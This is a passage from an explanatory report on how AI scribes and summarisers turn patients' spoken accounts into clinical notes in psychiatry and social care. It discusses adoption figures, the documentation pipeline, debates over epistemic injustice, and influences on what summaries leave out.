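# How AI Summaries Reframe What Patients Say About Themselves

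## How a patient's spoken account becomes a clinical note

A clinical note records what a patient reported in a meeting with a health professional, what the professional noticed, and what should happen next. The patient's report is especially important in psychiatry, because blood tests and scans cannot settle most psychiatric diagnoses, and a colleague who was not at the meeting knows the patient largely through what someone else wrote. Social workers keep similar records of their assessments, which councils rely on when deciding what support a person will get.

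Until recently, professionals wrote clinical notes themselves, from memory or from jottings. Language models now write many of the first drafts. An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a summariser (a language model that condenses a conversation or a set of records into a shorter text) to draft the note, which the professional edits and signs. This process turns the patient's account into professional prose. In this report, "patient's account" means what patients say about their experience, its causes, their reasons and their wishes. Some of the account is left out, some is reworded, and drafts occasionally include things the patient never said. Researchers have measured several of these changes, and philosophers of psychiatry have terms for cases in which a change wrongs the patient as well as misreporting them.

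British public services often call the products "transcription tools". Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, thinks the name is becoming inaccurate because many of the tools also summarise, write reports or support decisions (*Transcribing trust*, 2025). The transcript is an intermediate output that few people ever read.

### How widely professionals use AI scribes

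No single figure covers AI scribe use across health and social care, and the existing figures measure different things. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) looked at the 2,784 US hospitals that use records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor. By June 2025, 1,744 (62.6%) had adopted an AI scribe. That count is generous because it includes hospitals whose parent health system had only begun to install one. Epic's customers also make up only 42% of US hospitals.

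Doctors themselves report lower use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and early February, 30% of physicians said they used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. For billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, 28% said they used it, up from 21%. Neither question distinguishes between a scribe that listens to the consultation and a tool that the doctor types into.

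Australian estimates of AI scribe use depend heavily on who answers the survey. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (Ursin and Salloch, 2026) cites weekly online polls by the college of general practitioners in which current use rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. It also cites a survey that put regular use at 8% in 2024, after it had more than doubled in four months. Both sources show use rising, but how common it is remains unclear. In Britain, according to the Christian policy charity CARE, 98% of general practitioners have access to AI transcription through a single platform, Accurx, but access is weak evidence of use.

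English social care adopted these tools early. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one AI transcription tool in 2025. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), over half of English authorities were using language models to support social workers. Much of this is still trial use. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of authorities piloting the tools.

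The best source on individual workers is a June 2025 poll by the trade magazine Community Care, *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*. Of 861 practitioners, 30% said they used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% of 713 the previous September. Parker's estimate that around a third of social workers use generative AI with transcription capabilities is based on this poll. But the poll covered AI tools of any kind, so the share using an AI scribe was probably smaller.

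The pressure to adopt AI comes from paperwork. On 20 November 2026 the British government published its first guidance on AI to span children's and adult social care. The announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), relies on a pilot in Swindon. There the time to write up an assessment under the Care Act, the law that governs adult social care in England, fell from four hours to an hour and a half. The assessment conversation itself fell from an hour and a half to thirty minutes. The department presents both as savings, but the shorter conversation also leaves the person less time to give an account.

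### From the recording to the signed record

Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, professionals must tell patients at the start of a session that a scribe is running. They need not ask for explicit consent, but they should respect a patient's refusal. Two American psychiatrists, Roth and Ayers (2026), observe in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice* that consent at many institutions covers only the audio recording. A patient who agrees to be recorded may not know that the same system will also propose a diagnosis.

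Vendors seldom publish how their software turns a recording into a draft note, but *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for one product, QUIXXS. The team ran it on six simulated admission interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The interviews were in German, and nurses, junior doctors and lay volunteers played the patients. A smartphone placed to pick up both voices recorded each interview. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, transcribed the audio, and the software replaced details that could identify the speaker.

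The interviews averaged 2,684 words, and the transcripts had a word error rate of 9.44%, or roughly one wrong, missing or surplus word for every eleven spoken. Before counting errors, the researchers removed fillers such as "hmm" from both the machine's transcript and the human one used for comparison, and corrected the grammar of non-native speakers. A missing hesitation therefore could not count as an error. According to Roth and Ayers, most current products work from the transcribed words and do not analyse the sound, so they lose tone of voice too.

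QUIXXS then split each transcript into segments of about five minutes and used GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, to reduce each segment to its medically relevant content. It joined these partial summaries and used the result to fill in a template with preset headings. If a patient gives a reason in the fourth minute and mentions the decision it explains in the twelfth, GPT-4 processes the two separately and has to assess the relevance of each without the other. The study did not test the effect of this separation.

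The template also helps determine what the note includes. Gülegen and colleagues list fields for the patient's details, current complaints or reason for presentation, psychiatric and medical history, allergies, medication, social and family history, vegetative symptoms (such as sleep and appetite), psychopathology and a preliminary diagnosis. No field is reserved for what the patient believes is the cause. That belief can still be recorded under "current complaints" if the summariser hasn't already dropped it.

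Two psychiatrically trained raters then broke each report into yes-or-no items and checked them against the audio. On average, the AI reports matched the audio on 78% of items, compared with 94% for the interviewers' own reports. Since the transcripts were mostly right, a good part of that difference probably arose later, when the AI condensed the transcripts and filled in the form. The study used only six acted interviews, so it cannot establish much more than that, and a current model might well do better.

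Other products may generate the whole note in a single pass, make a separate call to the model for each section, or send sections to different models. Roth and Ayers stress that the clinician who signs the note cannot tell which method the product used. Clinicians can also dictate an afterthought or upload their own notes, and the scribe may merge these into its draft.

The draft note that appears on the professional's screen looks finished. NHS England asks users to check every draft, correct any inaccuracies before the text enters the record, and preferably add a line saying that a scribe helped to produce it. Among the social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed across 17 local authorities, some spent a few minutes checking drafts and others, Parker reports, spent hours.

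Checking the draft also depends on memory if the professional took no notes during the meeting. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* mentions clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, or did not remember the patient at the next visit. Some doctors employ human scribes to take notes during the consultation, and these scribes also hand over drafts for editing. But Ursin and Salloch describe human scribes as recording under supervision, and AI scribes as selecting and rearranging the information themselves.

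Once the professional signs the text, it becomes the final note and they are responsible for it. NHS England advises that an organisation could then delete the recording and transcript and keep only the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Patients have a right to copies of both while they exist, and a request halts deletion, but the suggested wording for professionals tells patients that the recording will be deleted as soon as the notes have been checked. NHS England stopped updating the website that carries this advice in March 2026, although its current collection, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), still has a part on information governance. If an organisation deletes the recording and transcript, a patient who later disputes the note can compare it only with their own memory.

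### The parts of a psychiatric note and its readers

A psychiatric note usually has three main parts. The history, or "history of present illness", is a narrative of what brought the patient in, how the trouble began and what the patient has tried. Past treatment, medication, family and social circumstances are recorded with it. The mental status examination is a structured description of how the patient's mind seemed to be working during the meeting. It covers appearance, speech, mood, the flow and content of thought, and "insight", the psychiatric term for a patient's awareness of being ill. The assessment and plan gives the diagnosis, or possible diagnoses, and the planned treatment. Only the history consists mainly of things the patient said, but all three parts appear in the same typeface under the same signature in the finished note.

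Roth and Ayers count five audiences for such a note. Colleagues read it to continue the treatment, insurers and billing departments use it to decide on payment, and lawyers may read it if something goes wrong. Patients became formal readers in the United States when the 21st Century Cures Act, which took effect in 2021, gave them direct and immediate access to their notes. The fifth audience is the psychiatrist who writes the note, because clinicians often work out what they think about a patient by writing. An AI scribe most obviously disturbs this last purpose, though nobody has yet tested in AI-assisted psychiatry whether reviewing a draft exercises the same judgement as writing one.

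The readers of a clinical note want different things. Ursin and Salloch, who also list hospital management and statistics among its uses, point to a trade-off between making the note precise enough for colleagues and making it clear enough for the patient. Somebody has to settle that trade-off whenever an AI scribe is set up, and all readers then get the wording chosen for one of them.

### Preserving, deleting and transforming

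Sociologists were studying how people reword each other's talk long before AI scribes existed. In *Formulations as Conversational Objects* (1979), John Heritage and Rod Watson examined the moments in ordinary conversation when a speaker sums up what has been said, as in "so you've been tired since the spring". They called this kind of summary a formulation. (Psychiatrists use the same word for their explanation of a patient's difficulties.) They argued that a formulation preserves some of what the other person said, deletes some of it, and transforms the rest by putting it in other terms.

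Notes written by hand do all of this too, as almost any note must. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes AI scribes in similar language, as systems that select, filter, summarise and reformulate the encounter. In conversation, however, when one person offers a formulation of what the other has said, the other can agree or say "no, that isn't it", and the talk continues from there. A draft note goes to the professional for approval, and the patient, if they see it at all, generally sees it after somebody has signed it.

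Studies of summarisers often use two automatic scores to measure how close a summary is to a reference text, typically one written by a person. ROUGE counts the words and short sequences of words that the two texts share. BERTScore compares meaning by using a language model to represent the words of each text as lists of numbers and calculating how closely they match, so synonyms also count towards the score. Both give a single figure for closeness, and a note can score well even if it shifts the blame for what happened.

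### An invented example

The following patient and note are invented, and serve as the running example from here on. During a psychiatric appointment, the patient says:

> "I stopped the tablets in March because they made me feel I was watching my life on telly. I told the last doctor. I'm not depressed, I'm worn out from looking after Mum. Some nights I think everyone would sleep better if I wasn't here, but I'd never do anything."

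The AI scribe's draft note reads:

> "Non-compliant with medication. Low mood, caregiver stress. Limited insight. Passive suicidal ideation, denies intent."

The patient's fifty spoken words have become fourteen in the note. Clinicians use "non-compliant" for a patient who does not take medication as prescribed, and "passive suicidal ideation" for thoughts of being dead, or that others would be better off, without a plan to act on them.

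## Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice in psychiatry

A draft note like the one in the example can leave out too much or misstate a detail. It can also wrong the patient. Philosophers discuss that possibility in terms from Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, which defines epistemic injustice as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". Writers on medicine and psychiatry have since taken up the two kinds she described, testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, though they disagree about how well either fits a consultation.

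### Fricker's two definitions

Testimonial injustice happens when a speaker "receives a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer" (Fricker's book, quoted in Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025, *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*). This means that the listener believes the speaker less than the speaker deserves, because of prejudice about a social group to which the speaker belongs. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) retells one of Fricker's examples, in which a white police officer stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says that it is, but the officer, out of racial prejudice, does not believe him. Listeners can also commit this injustice before anyone has spoken. *Medical misogyny* (2026), an article on women's healthcare in Britain, describes listeners who never ask for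 a person's view because they have already decided it is worth little.

The definition requires both a credibility deficit and prejudice. A known liar loses credibility for a good reason, so there is no deficit. Fricker also describes an extremely shy man who avoids the listener's eye and pauses mid-sentence, as though making up his story. A listener who doubts him is relying on a usually dependable sign that is misleading in this case. *Epistemic injustice in the therapeutic relationship in psychiatry* (Sakakibara, 2023) explains that Fricker calls this epistemic bad luck because the listener has done nothing morally objectionable. Not every stereotype is a prejudice, either. Crichton and colleagues point out that everybody uses generalisations to judge whom to believe, and that many of them are reliable. Generalisations become a problem when people have an emotional stake in them and keep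 them whatever the evidence.

Fricker adds that identity prejudice works unintentionally, so the officer need not have intended to disbelieve the driver. She is most concerned with systematic cases, where the same prejudice affects a person in different parts of life. If scientists at a conference discount a speaker because she is a philosopher of science, the injustice is incidental, though it may still harm her.

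Hermeneutical injustice occurs when the shared concepts for an experience are missing, so the person cannot make it understood and perhaps cannot understand it herself. This can happen even when the listener does not doubt her. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before it had a name. The gap counts as an injustice only if it persists because people like the speaker have had too small a part in making the concepts that everyone uses. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, cites another of Fricker's examples, from the American women's liberation movement. A woman and her husband had both blamed her for failings that she recognised, after a group discussion, as postnatal depression.

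In that story, medicine supplied the missing concept, and Aftab thinks it has usually done so. But he also thinks medical explanations can crowd out others. An autistic woman who has never come across the idea of neurodiversity may be able to think of herself only in terms of abnormality and deficit.

### How the concepts reached psychiatry

Carel and Kidd (2014) argued in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* that ill people are especially vulnerable to both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. Clinicians may presume that illness has made a patient confused or emotionally unstable, and so discount what the patient says. Much of the experience of illness is also hard to communicate, often because people lack shared concepts for it.

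Carel and Kidd open with a case from a day Carel spent shadowing a consultant paediatrician. A doctor was stitching a woman who had just given birth. She said that it really hurt, and nobody answered. When she called out again and asked about anaesthetic, the doctor calmly replied that there was no need, as he had nearly finished. Carel and Kidd concluded that the staff had either not fully registered her pain or not thought it worth a response. They also quote a doctor who said that patients tell him irrelevant things like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts", and that he has to listen for the important parts and ignore the rest. Critics have since disputed both examples.

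Crichton and colleagues went further and argued that people with mental disorders are more exposed to epistemic injustice than people with physical illnesses. Part of their explanation is that a mental disorder can interrupt someone's education, put them out of work and isolate them, and that other people then tend to blame them for these problems. Another part is that medical training teaches doctors to prefer "hard" evidence, such as scans and blood tests, to what patients report. Crichton and colleagues think that many psychiatrists keep this preference even though psychiatry has almost no hard evidence. They also point to stereotypes of mental illness, some of them attached to particular diagnoses. People tend to assume that dementia has destroyed all of a person's abilities when it has damaged only some. A listener who knows that someone with schizophrenia has one delusion may conclude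 that none of their beliefs are credible.

Such stereotypes can contain some truth. Crichton and colleagues report that 8% of people with schizophrenia commit a violent act in any one year, compared with 2% of the general population. But this difference gives a psychiatrist little reason to disbelieve a particular patient who says she has no violent thoughts.

They also describe a bind that matters for any written record of a patient. People who know psychiatric services well become reluctant to mention psychotic symptoms, because this may lead to a diagnosis, detention or forced medication. If they do mention them, a psychiatrist may infer that the illness is so severe that they can no longer hide it.

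The paper includes three cases. As a medical student in Munich, Crichton saw a young man who said he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion, but the man's claim turned out to be true. In the second case, staff detained a former nun who had filled her house with smoke by burning incense against evil spirits. A tribunal found that her beliefs fitted her faith and that there was no evidence of psychosis. The third patient had stood near a cliff edge for about an hour. He agreed to go into hospital, but the staff did not trust him to stay and detained him. His community nurse told the tribunal that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, had often gone to the same cliff, and had been a voluntary patient several times before, all of which was already in his hospital notes.

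Crichton and colleagues conclude from these cases that medical students should believe what psychiatric patients say unless there is good reason not to. The paper gives little direct evidence of what the staff thought about the patients or why, which weakens the support the cases give this rule.

Sakakibara discusses a clearer example, an experience of the American legal scholar Elyn Saks. Saks went to an emergency department with an unusual and severe headache. The doctor learned that she had been diagnosed with schizophrenia, assumed the headache was part of a psychotic episode, and sent her home without a proper examination. She had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The diagnosis was the doctor's only reason for doubt. Clinicians call this mistake diagnostic overshadowing.

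Prejudices about race and mental illness can also combine. *Stigma, race, and testimonial injustice in mental health detention* (2026), a study of compulsory treatment under the Mental Health Act, argues that professionals often dismiss or misread Black men's accounts of their distress, and that a psychiatric diagnosis can make this easier.

### What patients hold back, and concepts that clinicians do not use

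The philosopher Kristie Dotson widened Fricker's framework to include testimonial smothering, in which speakers choose to leave out what they don't expect the listener to understand. Sakakibara retells Dotson's example of Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black woman working in a public library, who told a white woman that she was researching how to raise Black sons in American society. The woman immediately asked how that differed from raising white sons. Harvin heard scepticism in the question, made an excuse and left.

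Dotson describes three connected circumstances in which people hold back what they could say: speaking seems unsafe, the listener seems unable to understand, and that inability comes from a harmful kind of ignorance. Sakakibara applies the idea to psychiatry using the example of a depressed gay man whose friend has revealed his sexuality to others. If his psychiatrist seems to know nothing about such problems, he may never mention what happened, though it may be a large part of why he is depressed. Even an accurate recording of that appointment could therefore lack this information without showing that anything was missing.

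Dotson's contributory injustice concerns patients who already have the words for their experience. Cullinan, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Spiritually significant hallucinations*, say it occurs when a marginalised group has the concepts it needs to make sense of an experience but the dominant group does not share them. *Epistemic conflict in neurodevelopmental assessment* (2026) focuses more on the listener, who refuses or fails to use the concepts needed to understand the speaker. For instance, people who hear voices have developed their own ways of understanding them in groups such as the Hearing Voices Network. A psychiatrist who accepts only a medical explanation may write down every word such a patient says and still not use the patient's concepts to understand it. Coining new terms would not help this patient, because the terms already exist and the psychiatrist has not learned them.

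Christopher Hookway noticed another way to exclude someone without disbelieving them. A pupil asks a question to advance a philosophical discussion, and the teacher treats it as a request for information. The teacher believes what the pupil reports but does not treat the pupil as a participant in the inquiry. Sakakibara calls this participant injustice and thinks it is common in professional work, because professionals seldom call a client's statement false but very often judge it irrelevant. Training reinforces the habit. In fieldwork Sakakibara cites, the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann found that new psychiatric trainees wrote long summaries of their interviews, then shorter ones as they advanced.

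Sakakibara gives the example of an old man with an anxiety disorder who cannot go out alone and has to ask his son to drive him everywhere, including to the clinic. At the end of the appointment he asks, "should I still stay on the meds?" The psychiatrist gives a medically correct answer about the risk of stopping. In Sakakibara's reading, the man is really worried about remaining a burden to his son. A note saying that he asked about continuing his medication would be accurate but would leave out that worry.

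### Bortolotti on reinterpreting before exploring

*Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine* (Bortolotti, 2025) describes the closest match in philosophy to what a summariser does. It examines consultations in which a patient reports their mood, feelings, intentions or concerns, often because the practitioner asked, and the practitioner challenges, distorts or reconstrues the report too early, before engaging with the patient about it.

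Bortolotti takes the term "agential epistemic injustice" from José Medina, who developed it in work on the American criminal justice system. Medina describes interrogators who accept a suspect's words only as a forced confession, listeners who distort what people say into something the speakers never meant, and listeners who withhold any proper response, so that speaking achieves nothing. In each case the person takes part in the exchange and loses power through it. Medina wrote about marginalised groups, and Bortolotti extends the idea to patients, a group that everyone joins at some point. She argues that it suits mental health care especially well because the stigma there attaches to people's ability to think and judge.

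Her evidence is two consultations from a British study of young people who went to emergency departments with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or low mood. The research team, which included Bortolotti, filmed the assessments and interviewed the patients immediately afterwards and three months later. Specialists examined the recordings using conversation analysis, which looks closely at how speakers respond to one another through words, tone and gesture.

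University counsellors sent the first patient, whom Bortolotti calls Robert. He says he feels miserable and suicidal. The practitioner remarks that he smiles sometimes, so there must be times when he is not miserable. When Robert mentions sports club events that evening, the practitioner asks whether they can safely say he would not end his life. "What tonight?" Robert asks, and agrees that he would not have done it that night. The practitioner then suggests there has been some miscommunication, since the people who brought him in had said he was suicidal. Robert says he is suicidal. He leaves with the address of a self-help website and advice to continue his counselling.

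Gemma, the second patient, has obsessive-compulsive disorder and feels that it stops her from eating more than 800 calories a day. "It's not letting me," she says of eating. The practitioner asks whether she is trying to have whatever she fancies, and later proposes that someone sit with her at mealtimes. The practitioner talks about the restriction as something Gemma can manage, although she describes it as outside her control.

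Bortolotti observes that the practitioners accepted statements that fitted their own view and built them into an explanation, which then guided their decision. They ignored or undermined statements that did not fit. For example, they kept Robert's "not tonight" but not what Gemma said about her lack of control. A summary can be selective in the same way without containing any false sentences.

Bortolotti asks practitioners to explore a patient's report before they dispute it, not to agree with it. They should need stronger grounds to dispute what someone feels than to dispute other kinds of claim, because people are normally the authorities on how things seem to them. She gives two clinical reasons. The first is that patients know how a problem affects their lives, and a practitioner who does not find out may settle on the wrong diagnosis or the wrong kind of help. The second is trust. Patients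 in the study said that when practitioners undermined their accounts, they became more distressed, less hopeful and less willing to seek help in another crisis. Three months later, Robert had been back to the emergency department twice, once after an overdose, and Gemma had lost enough weight to qualify for a diagnosis of anorexia. Bortolotti does not claim that better listening would have prevented either outcome.

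The argument is weakest on why the practitioners acted this way. Bortolotti says they may assume that a young person in crisis is not a competent source. They may also be trying to keep the person safe and encourage self-help when specialist services are overstretched, and she finds it hard to decide between these explanations. The recordings are good evidence that the practitioners reinterpreted first and explored little, but they cannot show that prejudice was the reason. Bortolotti also makes no claim about how common the problem is, and she chose the two consultations because the team had found them problematic.

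Her emphasis on timing poses a problem for AI scribes, even if we set aside whether software can hold an assumption about a patient. A summariser rewords the account after the conversation has ended and cannot ask what the patient meant, so the professional has to do any exploring, during the appointment or afterwards. In the running example, the summariser changed "I'm not depressed, I'm worn out from looking after Mum" to "Low mood, caregiver stress". A reader of the note cannot tell whether anyone asked the patient about that sentence before it was changed.

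### When doubt is fair

The psychiatrists Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim think psychiatry should resist calls to change its practice in the name of epistemic justice. In a 2023 article they concluded, as Aftab quotes them, that the concept "does not add significantly to existing standards of good clinical practice" and could make care worse.

The critics accept that psychiatrists sometimes commit epistemic injustice, but they object that advocates generalize from a handful of cases to the whole profession without evidence that the cases are typical. They add that ordinary standards already condemn most of the published examples. By those standards, the team that detained the man from the cliff should have read his notes. Psychiatrists also correct their own judgments. If a patient makes an unlikely claim, they interview him again, call his relatives and check old records, and over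 days they revise how much they believe him.

Kious, Lewis and Kim's most important argument is that a mental disorder sometimes affects what a person can reliably report, so a psychiatrist who ignored it would be ignoring evidence. Race and gender, by contrast, have no bearing on whether a person is reporting pain accurately, so a doctor who believes a patient less because of them is wrong. Kious and colleagues imagine a depressed patient in an emergency department who denies any recent suicide attempt, though he has a nearly toxic level of paracetamol in his blood and fresh marks around his neck. They would doubt him, and they worry that advocates of epistemic justice would call this morally wrong.

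The advocates who replied do not want clinicians to accept everything they hear. Harris, Spencer and Kidd (2023) say in *Should epistemic injustice matter to psychiatrists?* that no scholar in the field wants this, and Bortolotti says much the same. Aftab reads "believe patients" as a corrective that expresses support for people whom clinicians too often treat as unreliable. The two sides therefore agree about the patient with the marks on his neck.

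They do disagree about existing standards. Harris and colleagues answer that patients still report epistemic injustice despite those standards, and that some of the standards may be part of the problem. Aftab argues that good care already includes epistemic justice, just as it already excludes racism, so psychiatrists cannot use good care as a reason to ignore epistemic justice. Lubomira Radoilska and David Foreman made a similar case in the same journal. Aftab's point is fair, but it is also a partial concession, because if every clinician fully met the existing standards, the concept of epistemic injustice would add few new prohibitions. It would still help explain why lapses fall more heavily on some patients than on others.

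Harris and colleagues are less persuasive on how often injustice happens. They point to the many patients who say that nobody listened to them, and describe these reports as "interpretable as epistemic injustices". The reports can be interpreted that way, but they can also be interpreted as signs of haste or poor manners.

In a comment on Aftab's article, fellow psychiatrist Ronald Pies shows how to separate fair doubt from unfair doubt. If a patient with delirium (acute confusion) insists that there is a lion in the emergency room, the delirium is a good reason to doubt him. But if he then says that he feels sick, or that the nurse was rude, the delirium is not automatically a reason to doubt either statement. Credibility has to be judged claim by claim, because a diagnosis may be relevant to one claim and not to another.

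Sakakibara turns this into something like a rule, starting from a distinction that Fricker borrowed from the philosopher Edward Craig. An informant tells people things, while a source of information is something or someone that people draw conclusions from. A man who walks in with a wet umbrella is a source of information about the weather even if he says nothing. Fricker thought that testimonial injustice harms people chiefly by reducing them from informants to mere sources. Psychiatrists sometimes have to treat a patient as a source on purpose. When a student brings in an organisational chart of a shadowy group he believes has taken over the government, his psychiatrist treats the chart as a sign of psychosis rather than as evidence about the government.

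Sakakibara considers this justified if it meets three conditions. The psychiatrist must have grounds beyond the diagnosis itself. It must be for the patient's benefit. It must also go no further than necessary, so that the rest of what the patient says still counts as testimony. The doctor who sent Saks home met none of these conditions.

Sakakibara contrasts her with Mr M.G., a young African-Caribbean man with schizoaffective disorder, who threatened someone he accused of abusing a relative. A psychiatrist judged the accusation delusional and had him admitted against his will. The abuse turned out to be real. Abdi Sanati and Michalis Kyratsous, who published the case, considered it an injustice. Sakakibara calls it bad luck, because M.G. showed other signs of psychosis, including delusions about the television, and the threat of violence left no time to check. Sakakibara admits that most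 real cases lie somewhere between these two, with both evidence and prejudice contributing to the psychiatrist's judgment. How much proof a psychiatrist needs also depends on which mistake would do more damage.

By this standard, the words "limited insight" in the example need support from something other than the patient's disagreement with a diagnosis of depression.

### What the evidence can bear

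In *A Critical Perspective on Research on Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* (2025), Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen questioned the evidence more forcefully than Kious, Lewis and Kim had. They looked for studies measuring how much epistemic injustice there is in healthcare and, to their "surprise and dismay", found none. They list nine claims that authors in the field repeat, including that the injustice is common and that psychiatric patients suffer it more than others. The papers that first made these claims acknowledged that the claims lacked empirical support, but later papers often cite them as if they had provided that support.

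Nobody has settled how to recognise a case of epistemic injustice. Some published cases rely on an observer's judgement, and the authors never asked the patient. Others rely only on the patient's complaint. Nielsen and colleagues ask what should happen when the two disagree, and recommend studying both the patient's experience and the clinician's biases.

They then return to the woman with the stitches. With one stitch to go, a local anaesthetic might have hurt her more than finishing without it, because it would have meant at least two more needle pricks. The doctor may have heard her, made a reasonable decision and failed to explain it. They do not raise another possibility, which appears in *Inaudible and invisible* (2026), a paper on pain. It reports an argument by the philosopher Wiggleton-Little that clinicians sometimes dismiss pain because it does not move them to act, which is a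 different failing from disbelief. The paper also describes a proposal to treat a clinician's reluctance to ask further questions as a separate injustice, which can occur without either of Fricker's two kinds.

Carel and five co-authors answered in August 2026 with *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"* (Byrne, Carel and colleagues, 2026). In the longest part, on evidence, they argue that a social phenomenon like this one needs many methods, including case studies and patients' testimony, and that the standards of biomedical trials do not suit it. Nielsen and colleagues had also argued that doctors disregard irrelevant remarks deliberately, and that this is not testimonial injustice because prejudice in Fricker's sense must be unintentional. The reply points out that someone can have a conscious reason and an unconscious prejudice at once. The doctor with the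 needle may sincerely have judged that stopping was pointless while also assuming, without noticing, that women exaggerate pain after childbirth.

Byrne and colleagues' logic is right, but they have shown only that prejudice could have been present, which is true of any dismissal. Their reply does not remove Nielsen and colleagues' worry that claims of injustice might become impossible to disprove. Research on stigma helps more. Byrne and colleagues mention a questionnaire that asks health professionals whether they would attribute a physical symptom such as chest pain to a patient's mental illness. Clinicians who say they would are describing what happened to Saks. But the questionnaire measures attitudes, and researchers would still have to show what those clinicians do in a consultation.

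The lettuce remark could be medically relevant, because leafy vegetables contain a lot of nickel and can cause joint pain in people with systemic nickel allergy syndrome. The syndrome disproportionately affects women, and Byrne and colleagues argue that sexism is one reason why so little is known about such conditions. A doctor can therefore judge a remark's relevance honestly and still perpetuate an old injustice, because exclusion helped create a gap in the medical knowledge behind that judgement. Nielsen and colleagues largely set hermeneutical injustice aside, so their criticisms do not address this argument.

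Both papers agree that illness can limit what a person is able to report. Nielsen and colleagues think the field pays too little attention to this. Byrne and colleagues answer that listeners often mistake a local or temporary limit, such as the effect of a sedative, for a general and permanent one.

Byrne and colleagues concede that there are few systematic studies of epistemic injustice. They cite a large Norwegian online survey in which patients who reported more of it also reported more loneliness and depression. This is a start, but depression might itself make people feel unheard, and the survey gives only the patients' side. Færge, Muldtofte and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing epistemic injustice in healthcare*, object to the demand for large quantitative studies. They fear that it repeats the original exclusion by treating suffering as real only after someone has turned it into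 data. This is a good reason to take an individual complaint seriously before any survey exists, but it is not evidence that the injustice is widespread. *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences*, published in October 2026, only sets out a plan for reviewing the evidence on psychosis.

### A checklist for claims of injustice

A bad experience or a mistaken judgement is not enough to establish any of these injustices. Taking Fricker's conditions together with the points that her successors and critics have added, a claim should meet all five of the following:

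1. The patient said something, held it back or could not put it into words, and there is an identifiable point at which a listener disbelieved, reworded, ignored or discouraged it.
2. On the evidence available at the time, the patient deserved more belief or more attention on that particular matter.
3. The shortfall has an unfair cause. For testimonial injustice this is prejudice about who the patient is. For hermeneutical injustice it is a gap in shared concepts that exclusion keeps open, and for contributory injustice a failure to take up concepts that patients already have. In Bortolotti's cases it is an unsupported assumption about the patient's competence, which the practitioner acts on before exploring the report.
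4. Honest error, a sound judgement of relevance or a simple lack of time does not explain the shortfall on its own.
5. The patient lost something as a knower, because what they knew could not properly inform how others understood them or what others decided.

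## What summaries leave out

A transcript can aim to keep everything, but a note as short as the one in the running example has to leave something out. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that turning a transcript into a record requires a judgement about what can safely be omitted. The note's length, the template's headings and the model's training all influence that judgement.

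### What steers the selection

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models treat as important by having them summarise the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The method scores each summary from 0 to 1 on how fully it covers each topic in the document. A topic that is still covered at 10 words ranks high for the model, and one that appears only at 200 words ranks low. The method assumes that a well-behaved model drops the least important material first, but a patient might rank the same topics differently from the model.

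Training can change how a model ranks topics. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) cites work by Peter and colleagues, who followed a family of models through post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. They found that some topics became more prominent from one stage to the next, while others became less so. A vendor that moves its scribe to a newer model could therefore change what the notes leave out, even if the template and length stay the same.

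The effect of templates on what a summary includes is easier to see. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just tried a scribe on actors playing patients. The scribe filled in a psychiatric template and noted in the draft when nobody had raised one of its topics, such as the patient's forensic history (any involvement with the criminal law). The psychiatrists liked these "not done" remarks because they exposed gaps in their own questioning. But the remarks cover only topics that have a heading in the template. The template in the Berlin study of simulated admissions had no field for the patient's belief about the cause of their problem, so a note based on it could omit that belief without showing any gap.

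A third influence is the notes that models learn from. American clinicians write notes to justify payment as well as to inform colleagues, and the notes have come to focus on diagnoses, test results and treatments. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026) argues that AI scribes trained on such notes learn the same focus and leave out patients' preferences and circumstances. The argument is plausible, and the paper's own experiment is relevant to it, though not quite in the way one might expect.

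### Asking models to keep the patient's life in view

A team based mainly at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and the University of Plymouth ran the experiment. They began by asking people in Devon what a summary should contain. They interviewed ten patients and eight clinicians (seven general practitioners and a district nurse) about five domains: lifestyle and daily routines, support systems and beliefs, health goals and challenges, emotional and mental health, and sources of meaning.

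The patients' answers varied with age. Older people wanted their notes to record daily routines, because these showed how independent they still were, and some linked what gave their lives meaning to decisions such as avoiding residential care or refusing resuscitation. Younger people talked more about trauma, relationships, work and, in some cases, fear of child protection services. Bereavement and the strain of caring for a relative also came up. The clinicians wanted much of the same information, but in a short, structured form, preferably bullet points.

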